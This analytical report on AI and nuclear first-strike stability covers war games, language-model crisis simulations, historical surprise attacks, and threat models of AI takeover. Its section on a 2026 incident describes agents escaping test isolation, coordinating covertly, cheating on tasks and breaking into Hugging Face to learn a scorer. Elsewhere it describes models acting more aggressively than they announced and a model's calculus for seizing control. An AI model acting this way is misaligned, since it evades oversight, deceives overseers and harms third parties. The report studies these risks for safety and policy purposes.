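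A short outage might still be enough for A to eliminate B's silos. If B lost contact with them for an hour, submarine-launched missiles could destroy them in the first ten or fifteen minutes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because a delay could give A time to destroy the trucks and submarines as well. Russia combined cyber and physical attacks in 2022, when it disrupted the Viasat satellite network as it invaded Ukraine. But an hour's delay would help A against submarines only if it already knew where they were, and a submarine commander who heard nothing from home might open the sealed letter.

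A's advantage in cyberspace could also be brief. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in its tests, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so B could search its own networks for security flaws with tools only a few months behind A's public ones. The gap might be larger if A kept its best models secret. B would also have to fix the flaws it found, and in a large military with old equipment that could take longer than finding them.

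## Mistakes that leave no second attempt

B can repair a software flaw if it finds it in time. Engineers make most technologies reliable by working out why something failed and trying again. If one strike could decide a conflict, at least three parties would lose that chance. A could not rehearse the attack on the real target, B could not rebuild its defences after a decisive defeat, and the people who build a very capable AI might be unable to correct it once it acted against them.

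### An attack that A cannot rehearse

Fearon, writing for Perry World House and RAND, contrasts a disarming strike with running a national air traffic system. Air traffic managers handle many flights every day and can see how often something goes wrong. A disarming strike would happen only once, nobody could test it beforehand, and it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. Fearon can't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The attacker could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the target, and there would be no real results to check them against. A better AI might make better forecasts, but the attacker's leaders would struggle to tell whether those forecasts were better or badly misleading.

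A statistical rule called the rule of three can help estimate how much testing A would need. Suppose an operation fails with probability f each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. After 300 trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. In general, n trials without a failure put this upper limit at about 3/n. The true rate could be much lower. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

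A can test parts of the attack, for instance by firing missiles on its own ranges or tracking its own submarines. But suppose the attack has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must work, and A wants a 99 percent chance of success. Each step can then fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, A would need about 300,000 trials of each step without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence. Backup weapons and sensors would reduce the number of trials needed, because A could then tolerate some failures.

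Even that many trials would help only if they resembled the real event. A's submarines sound different from B's, and A's practice networks don't have B's engineers defending them. As with the hidden flaw in the earlier example, more trials would not reduce the risk that B has a defence A's tests left out.

A could learn more by probing B's real systems, but B might notice the probing and repair the systems. The danger is greater with nuclear command networks. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani warns that testing a cyberattack on such a network could start an accidental nuclear war.

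All this weakens the case for striking first. In the earlier bargaining example, no settlement was possible when whichever side attacked first had a 0.9 chance of winning and war cost each side 0.15. If both governments distrusted their untested plans enough to put that chance at 0.6, a settlement would be possible again.

However, governments do sometimes use untested weapons. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having set off a bomb of that design before. Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if the bomb failed, so the United States risked far less than A would. A leader who faced retaliation would have more reason to be careful, but an overconfident one would have no failed test to change his mind. B can't run the test either, so it can't be sure that A's attack would fail.

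### What the target can practise

In a long war, a side that does badly at first can adapt, as both sides have in Ukraine. A side with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent this by stopping its opponent from developing anything new. The opponent might not discover that its decoys didn't work until it had already lost.

B has the advantage of owning the target. It can test its defenses by sending drones after its own submarines and using its AI to attack its own command network, while A has to guess what it will find there. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments begin rigorously reviewing their nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit. But B can practise only against attacks that its people or its AI can think of, so surviving 300 mock attacks by B's AI is weak evidence that the network would survive an attack by A's better AI.

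B only has to leave A in serious doubt, though, and a decoy with an even chance of working may be enough.

B could also make the opposite mistake and launch its missiles because of a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make it harder for A to prevent retaliation, but it would also increase the risk of a mistaken launch, because an AI short of superintelligence might miss something that a human officer would grasp intuitively.

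### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the builders of a very capable AI face a similar problem with alignment, which means getting the AI to pursue the goals they intend. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that they would have to succeed on the "first critical try".

He argues that while an AI is weak, its builders can watch it misbehave, retrain it and try again. At some level of ability, it can kill them or stop them from retraining it. They have to align it before it reaches that level, but they can test it only under the earlier, safer conditions, so the alignment must carry over to conditions in which nobody has observed the AI. If it doesn't, there may be no one able to learn from the failure.

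In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that human science might manage alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He illustrates the value of retries with an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks used a smooth, S-shaped function called a sigmoid. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which returns its input or zero, whichever is larger, worked much better. He expects people to reach the first critical try at alignment before they have found the simple, robust methods that long experience would teach.

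Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after, and discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and no climber can see which rung that is. Both the rewards and the fear that B will climb higher give A a reason to keep climbing.

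*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents but never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Leaving out the successes would make sense if AI had a single threshold after which recovery was impossible, but the essay argues that experience so far doesn't suggest one. If AI improves gradually, builders can use what they learn from each generation's failures to improve their methods for the next.

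A review in Lawfare, an American national-security publication, also considers the book's central thesis unproven. It says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. That last question matters here because weaker systems might first do serious but survivable damage, which could persuade governments to impose controls.

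A comment under *A non-review* replies that gradual progress doesn't solve the problem. Builders still have to move from a situation where they can learn from failures to one where a failure kills them, and what they learned in the first must hold in the second.

An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if each improvement in its ability is small. Suppose an AI values taking control at 1, trying and failing at 0, and continuing to obey at 0.6. It will try to take control only when its chance of success exceeds 60 percent. If that chance rises from 10 to 50 percent over five generations, the AI behaves well in all five and passes hundreds of its builders' tests. If the chance reaches 65 percent in the sixth generation, it attacks.

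The same calculation supports the critics more if some dangerous AIs act too early. An AI that expected its builders to replace it soon might value continued obedience at only 0.05. It would then try to take control with a 10 percent chance of success, and nine times out of ten it would fail and give people a warning. But the builders must also correct the cause, because training that only punished failed attempts might teach the next AI to wait.

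### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 partly tests both views. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran many copies as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended to isolate most of them from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

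METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their methods, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

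OpenAI's technical report traces some of this behaviour to training. The company had unknowingly rewarded earlier versions for cheating by probing their surroundings. It had also trained models to work together through an approved channel, and believes that this led some to communicate without permission. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. These findings support the critics, since each gives engineers something specific to fix before they build a stronger model.

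OpenAI stopped using the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It also paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

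People can learn from a warning only if they act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to one of the tests, but on-call staff said they didn't need to stop it. In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new route and started another board. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws, but the models still tended to look for others.

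OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so it may do less well on the next one. Such monitoring also depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, and these agents often wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. METR found disguised commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers, but an AI trying to avoid retraining would have more reason to fool them.

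METR's evidence also has gaps. Its investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and some refused to join the attack when they realised what it involved. OpenAI could still shut them down, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what an AI would do if it could prevent a shutdown. More incidents of the same kind wouldn't make the evidence better. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. None was a global catastrophe, but all 44 involved systems that people could still stop. The rule of three gives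 an upper bound of about 7 percent on the share of catastrophes among incidents like these, and that bound doesn't apply to systems people can't stop. A large enough catastrophe might also leave nobody to record it.

Investigating the causes of an incident is more useful than counting its survivors. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. If the experts find that impossible tasks encourage cheating, developers can remove those tasks before training a stronger model. The incident doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim, which is about whether such fixes will still work once an AI could win.

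### How long stability took to build

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July. If agents from a laboratory in A had entered B's military network instead, B might have had to decide how to respond while A's government sincerely denied any involvement.

Automated defences could make that decision in seconds. Brundage, in the volume from Perry World House and RAND, warns of a flash war, in which fighting between automated systems escalates faster than humans can intervene. He compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Hotlines might be too slow unless governments adapt them in advance, and he sees no public evidence that they have done much to prepare.

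Brundage notes that Cold War stability took a long time to develop. Strategists worked out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, while governments invested in diplomacy, talks between their militaries and other confidence-building measures. They also learned from crises they survived. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and issued their joint statement on strategic stability only in 1990. By contrast, Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it already does among AI companies. Even if it took longer, a government that believed it had only weeks might feel compelled to strike first.

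A and B could reuse hotlines and the idea that forces able to survive an attack make war less likely. Armies also adopt new technology more slowly than companies do. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They say AI more advanced than humans still has no equivalent of the procedures the superpowers developed for nuclear weapons.

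Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, ways to verify compliance, and incentives for countries and companies to take part. In 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave governments little more than two years to prepare. By comparison, the hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

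## What war games and simulations show

War games and simulations can help test whether machine speed and the fear of being second push decision-makers to strike early. They let people act out how a government might decide what to do in the last weeks before a rival becomes unbeatable, since nobody has observed a real case.

The fear of being second would start a war by leading a government to attack deliberately, while machine speed could start one that no government chose.

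### Fighting that outruns its commanders

Brundage's warning about a flash war, in the Perry World House and RAND volume, is mainly about speed. Suppose A programs its drones to fire at any radar that locks onto them. B programs its radars to lock onto any drone within 50 kilometres, and its missile batteries to destroy anything that fires at a radar. A single drone blown off course could start a battle within seconds, even if every machine worked as programmed.

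Brundage's comparison is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated programs kept selling as prices fell, and the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points before recovering most of them that afternoon. The fall stopped after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a conflict between A and B, no authority could pause both sides, and nobody could cancel a missile strike afterwards.

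The comparison is also weaker because trading programs are all connected through the same markets, while a drone battle need not spread to submarines and missile silos. It might end when the drones ran out. It could become a major war only if other automated systems reacted to it or leaders treated it as the start of a planned attack.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several similar fears. Autonomous weapons might escalate a fight by accident and make it harder to send clear signals in a crisis, and planners might rely on AI recommendations that they can't check. CSIS objects that most of these arguments had never been explored outside the academic literature.

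*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an early war game on AI conflict. Human players managed a crisis in East Asia with forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve. Giving machines more freedom makes a threat more believable because the player has less chance to back down, but it also makes an accident more likely.

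### People in the room

RAND has since built a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, set after a breakthrough on the way to AGI. They simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group has to work out what the crisis means and recommend a response. Rich Girven describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative.

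Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response than those who did not. This is some of the most direct evidence from human players that the fear of being second affects decisions. However, nobody assigned the players their beliefs, so those who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. An aggressive response can also be much milder than bombing a data centre, such as spending more on a race.

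Fear of coming second can be stronger than the military facts justify. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares today's AI race with the race to build battleships before the First World War. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, yet it fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700. In AI, by contrast, policymakers seem to regard second place as total defeat. A war-game player who holds that belief will see a reason to act early even if the scenario doesn't provide one.

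Other games have examined how people share decisions with machines. Breaking Defense reported on a US Army exercise set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war against American military networks. The players, who included US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies, faced repeated AI-driven attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, suggested afterwards that the Army might accept a different level of risk in wartime when deciding how closely to involve people.

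That would be a reasonable choice for a defender losing a network every few minutes. But a government could also reach the conditions for a flash war this way, without deciding that machines should run one. If A and B each hand over more of their cyber defence whenever the other's attacks get faster, people could end up with little control over the exchange.

The enemy in a game may not be a state. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another of the RAND scenarios, Robot Insurgency, four times. In it, the committee must respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such a committee has no enemy capital to threaten, and it may not know at first that no government is behind the attack. If it mistook the agents for a rival's cyber force, the fear of striking second could lead it to attack an uninvolved country.

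### Games against an AI opponent

In some recent games, people play against an AI model. The National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University ran one for defence attachés from NATO countries, with an AI system playing Russia. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes five turns that covered about 24 hours of a crisis. Both the humans and the AI had incomplete information. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of the US Congress played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing.

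An AI opponent is cheap and always available, but people who play against it may learn how the model behaves rather than how the country would. NSI therefore asked the attachés, and Russia experts who had not taken part, whether the AI behaved in ways they recognised as Russian. This check is useful but limited, because experts can only compare the AI's moves with what Russia has done before, and they have never seen Russia respond to a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

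Earlier research gives a reason for caution about simulations that use language models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. Kenneth Payne of King's College London writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models in the study also failed to reflect meaningful differences in an opponent's character. A model told to play Russia might therefore behave much as it would if told to play any other country.

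### Twenty-one nuclear crises between models

Payne used no human players. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each model played every other model six times and itself once, over 329 turns in total. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated more risk.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options, described in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's move within the turn. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about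 the replacement.

The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers. Each model took part 14 times, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

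In the study's 21 two-sided games, 32 of the 42 sides, or about 76 percent, used tactical nuclear weapons. News coverage often gave a figure of 95 percent, and AI Frontiers repeats it, saying the models reached for the nuclear trigger that often. But 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. It did so by the fourth turn of the scenario whose briefing favours whoever strikes first. But on the fourth turn of a game in the same scenario, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. Claude was describing Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which Gemini acted on.

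GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The same accident during a diplomatic protest would have done far less harm. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and some models tried to exploit them. After one accident, Claude reasoned that the move would look intentional to its rival and might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, so a hotline would have helped only if Claude had chosen to use it.

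Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level move and 18 percent of the time after the use of tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of all choices.

### What a deadline does

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, a fixed final turn that the players knew about, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight.

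A difference this large is unlikely to be luck. If the nine uses had fallen at random among GPT-5.2's 14 appearances, the chance of them including all eight deadline games would be 6 in 2,002, or about 0.3 percent. But the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

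For 18 turns of one game, GPT-5.2 announced bold moves but made mild ones. Gemini noticed the pattern of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack. On the nineteenth and last turn, GPT-5.2 instead launched the nuclear campaign that an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

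Rivals that rely on a record of good behaviour face the same problem. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle range of the escalation ladder, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Even if A's AI kept every small promise for ten years, B would still know little about whether it would keep a large one once doing so put A at a disadvantage.

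B's obvious deadline is the date when A becomes able to disarm it. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a system advising B might recommend restraint for years and then an attack shortly before that date. But B would not know the date. A might be ready next month or in three years, so B might keep waiting or act much too early. Payne's games had either a known deadline or none, so they don't test how a player behaves when the deadline is uncertain.

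These simulations also don't test machine speed, because a model could reason as much as it needed before each move while its opponent waited. The experiments in *AI as Strategist* (2026) come closer to Brundage's worry. They point to a world in which AI agents make dozens of strategic moves a day, constantly looking for an advantage. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. *AI as Strategist* warns that human leaders might become "helpless observers".

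### Why the models escalate

Payne's results fit those of Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. League and Dawson argue that nobody knows why such models escalate and that researchers should find out.

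The cause matters because some causes would disappear outside a game. Payne's games always produced a winner, even when they ended in nuclear attack. Suppose a leader counts giving up some territory as a loss of 10 and a war as a loss of 100. A nuclear threat would either make the rival back down, with no loss to the leader, or lead to the war. The threat would make sense only if it worked more than 90 percent of the time. But a player who treats every defeat as equally bad also counts losing the war as a loss of 10, so if that player is losing, the threat makes sense even with a 1 percent chance of working. A model that thinks it is playing to win may therefore reason correctly about the game and still make threats that would be mistakes in a real crisis.

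The wording of a scenario can also prompt the behaviour that researchers then observe. In Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning in every game favoured acting before the balance shifted. The scenario may have encouraged this, since Claude wrote in one game that it "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The result is therefore weaker support for theories of preventive war than it appears. Testing whether models tend towards preventive attack would require running the same crisis with that statement removed.

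Payne suggests two explanations for why the models made no concessions. Training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or the models may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. Either would be a concern in an AI that advised a real government. The deadlines are also less likely to explain the lack of concessions, because it occurred in every game.

Payne ran all his simulations in English, but the language of the prompt may also influence a model's advice. Earlier studies had found that a model's values can differ between languages, and that prompts in other languages can sometimes get around its safety training. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a language's associations in the training data could instead make a model more restrained, with Japanese as the example in its title. This is plausible, since Japan is the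 only country to have suffered nuclear attack in war. But if a government's choice of language affected its AI's advice on nuclear war, that would be a reason not to rely on the advice.

Differences between developers' models may persist from one version to the next. In about 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found Gemini models ruthless and OpenAI's models very cooperative, even when cooperation was disastrous for them. Newer models showed similar tendencies in the nuclear games. But GPT-5.2's tendency to cooperate disappeared under a deadline, so a buyer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its safety.

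### Whether anyone would give a model the decision

AI Frontiers argues that experiments like Payne's concern a situation that will not arise, because no government would let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. A rival could try to manipulate the data the AI relied on, and there is no data from an actual nuclear war between two armed states to train it on. American law calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

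Its strongest point is that leaders confident enough to reach the top of a government are unlikely to give away the most important decision they could ever make. A democratic leader who proposed doing so would probably lose office, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. China's leaders want machines that help them control their forces from Beijing.

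This is persuasive for peacetime and for a direct order to launch, but less so for a state that fears a disarming strike and wants to be able to retaliate even without its leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A weak state might therefore benefit from automating part of the decision, and it would want its rivals to know it had.

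AI could influence even a leader who keeps full authority. AI Frontiers agrees, and argues that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war. An American president has traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors, partly with the help of AI, could reduce that to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea proposed. Kennedy's advisers suggested some of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but had time to reject them.

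If an AI system produced the first assessment in a seven-minute crisis, everyone could settle on its suggestion. The president would still make the decision, but would have no time to form an independent view of the evidence. Payne's results matter here even if no model ever has launch authority, because they show that a model's advice can change sharply when the scenario includes a deadline. They don't measure how often a president would follow the advice. Testing that would require an experiment that gives human leaders AI advisers, including some advisers that are deliberately too aggressive.

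### From a game to a real crisis

Games with human players are most useful for studying how players reach a decision. An article in War on the Rocks argues this especially about games run only once or twice. Players can explain afterwards which intelligence they ignored, or whether being on a team made them more aggressive. Six runs of Two Moonshots can reveal an argument that officials find convincing, but six groups are far too few to show how often real officials would act on it.

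Simulations with models have the opposite strength, because a researcher can run the same crisis thousands of times and change only a sentence, a deadline or the language. This makes them good for measuring how framing affects choices, although Payne's study had only 21 games, too few to separate the many influences in it. Models also write out their reasoning, which came to about 780,000 words in that study. But this reasoning may not be what caused the choices, and a model that never has to live through a war may explain its decisions in terms that no government would accept.

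Neither kind of game can give the probability of a real strike, because each begins with a crisis already under way. If real leaders in such a crisis used tactical nuclear weapons at the 76 percent rate seen in Payne's games, a 1 percent annual chance of a crisis would mean an annual risk of nuclear use of about 0.8 percent. If the annual chance of a crisis were one in 10,000, the risk would be a hundred times smaller. The games don't measure how likely a crisis is, and the 76 percent rate would itself change with the rules for winning.

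Designers of war games also have to guess what the enemy's AI can do. Planners could once study an opponent's doctrine and recent wars, but according to AI Frontiers, governments will probably hide what their military AI can do. If so, the first direct clash between two advanced systems will probably happen in a real conflict, before either side has war-gamed against the other's system.

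## What real first strikes have achieved

Real first strikes are useful evidence because games leave out much of what decides a war, including enemy actions the designers never thought of. No past attacker had superintelligence, but these cases show how much an early advantage can achieve before the other side adapts.

| Case | Immediate gain | Did the target recover? | How long it lasted | Likeness to a very large AI lead |
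|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | None by force | Yes, with its own bomb in 1949 | Four years | A unique weapon, but very few of them |
| Germany against France, 1940 | Cut off the main Allied armies | Only in 1944, with its allies' help | Six weeks, then five years against others | Small, as weapons were about equal |
| Japan against the US, 1941 | Crippled a battleship fleet | Yes, within months | Nearly four years | Small, as the attacker was weaker |
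| Israel against Egypt, 1967 | Destroyed most of an air force | Yes, within six years | Six days | Moderate, as the target was briefly helpless |
| Russia against Ukraine, 2022 | Cut off a satellite network | Yes, within weeks | More than four years | Small |
| US and Israel against Iran, 2026 | Killed the supreme leader | A new leader in eight days | More than eight months | Moderate, but Iran had no nuclear weapons |

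### The atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. This is the closest real case to A having a capability that B lacks entirely, and the United States did not use the bomb against the Soviet Union. Why it didn't matters because only some of the possible reasons would also apply to a state with superintelligence.

One reason is that there were very few bombs. The United States had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948 (David Alan Rosenberg, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950*, 1982). Even in 1948, none was ready for use. A team of 39 men needed two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry it.

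American officers also doubted that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949, a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing about ten times as many people.

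In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gives political and moral reasons why the United States did not launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate one, and they did not want to start another war so soon or to look like the aggressor.

The shortage of bombs could by itself explain American restraint in 1946, but not in the early 1950s, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and then more than a thousand. Eisenhower still objected to a preventive war, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate to some extent. No country has ever had a nuclear monopoly that its own generals thought could win a major war, so nobody knows whether moral and political restraint would have been enough to prevent a first strike.

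An AI lead would remove some of these obstacles. A could copy a new cyber weapon almost instantly, so it would not be limited to about a dozen copies for two years. Moral objections might also be weaker, because a cyberattack that disabled missiles could kill far fewer people than bombing 70 cities. A would still have doubts about whether the attack would work, perhaps greater ones than the United States had, because the United States had already used two atomic bombs in war. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore fairly weak evidence that A would hold back.

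The monopoly also ended sooner than the Americans expected. In July 1949, the CIA judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. An official who relied on that estimate would have thought there were about four years left to decide what to do, when there were less than two months. Soviet spies had helped to speed up the work by stealing the American design. A might similarly misjudge how long its lead would last, particularly if B had secretly copied A's models.

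The United States got less power over the Soviet Union from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by air and did not try to force the roads open. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with opponents that had no nuclear weapons. He doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a country win its everyday international disputes.

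### Three surprise attacks

Germany's attack on France in May 1940 was a surprise even though the two countries had been at war for eight months. The Allies expected the main attack to come through Belgium, but most of the German tanks came through the wooded Ardennes farther south. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, which cut off the Allied armies in the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

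Germany's advantage came from a risky plan and from commanders who acted quickly on early success, while French orders took too long to reach the front. Its equipment was no better overall, and the Allies had more tanks, so a quick victory over a major power does not require a large technological lead. The speed of German decisions most resembles an AI advantage, since an army with AI staff officers might react in minutes when its opponent needed hours.

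But Germany had defeated only one of its enemies. More than 300,000 Allied soldiers escaped from Dunkirk, Britain fought on, protected by the Channel, and Germany lost the war five years later. If A disarmed B in the same way, A might still face B's allies.

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 came even closer to a disarming strike. Israeli aircraft destroyed roughly 300 Egyptian planes in a day. Most were on the ground, and most of those were hit in the first few hours. Israel kept only about a dozen fighters at home to defend its cities. Without air cover, the Egyptian army in the Sinai collapsed within days.

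Israel had some advantages that A would lack. Its pilots had practised for years on dummy airfields, because the real targets were fixed runways. Israel could also accept a few failures, since an Egyptian plane that survived could not destroy Tel Aviv. A 95 percent success rate would have been excellent against an ordinary air force, though it was close to useless in the earlier arithmetic about nuclear weapons.

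With Soviet help, Egypt replaced its aircraft, built concrete shelters for them and set up a belt of anti-aircraft missiles along the Suez Canal. In October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the canal in a surprise attack, protected by those missiles. The 1967 strike won a war quickly, but it didn't end the rivalry or stop Egypt from developing a response.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 resembles B's choice in the bargaining example more than A's. B attacks because its chances will be worse next year, and Japan attacked for the same reason. Japan was the weaker country, with an economy perhaps a fifth the size of America's, and an American oil embargo was weakening it further. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944.

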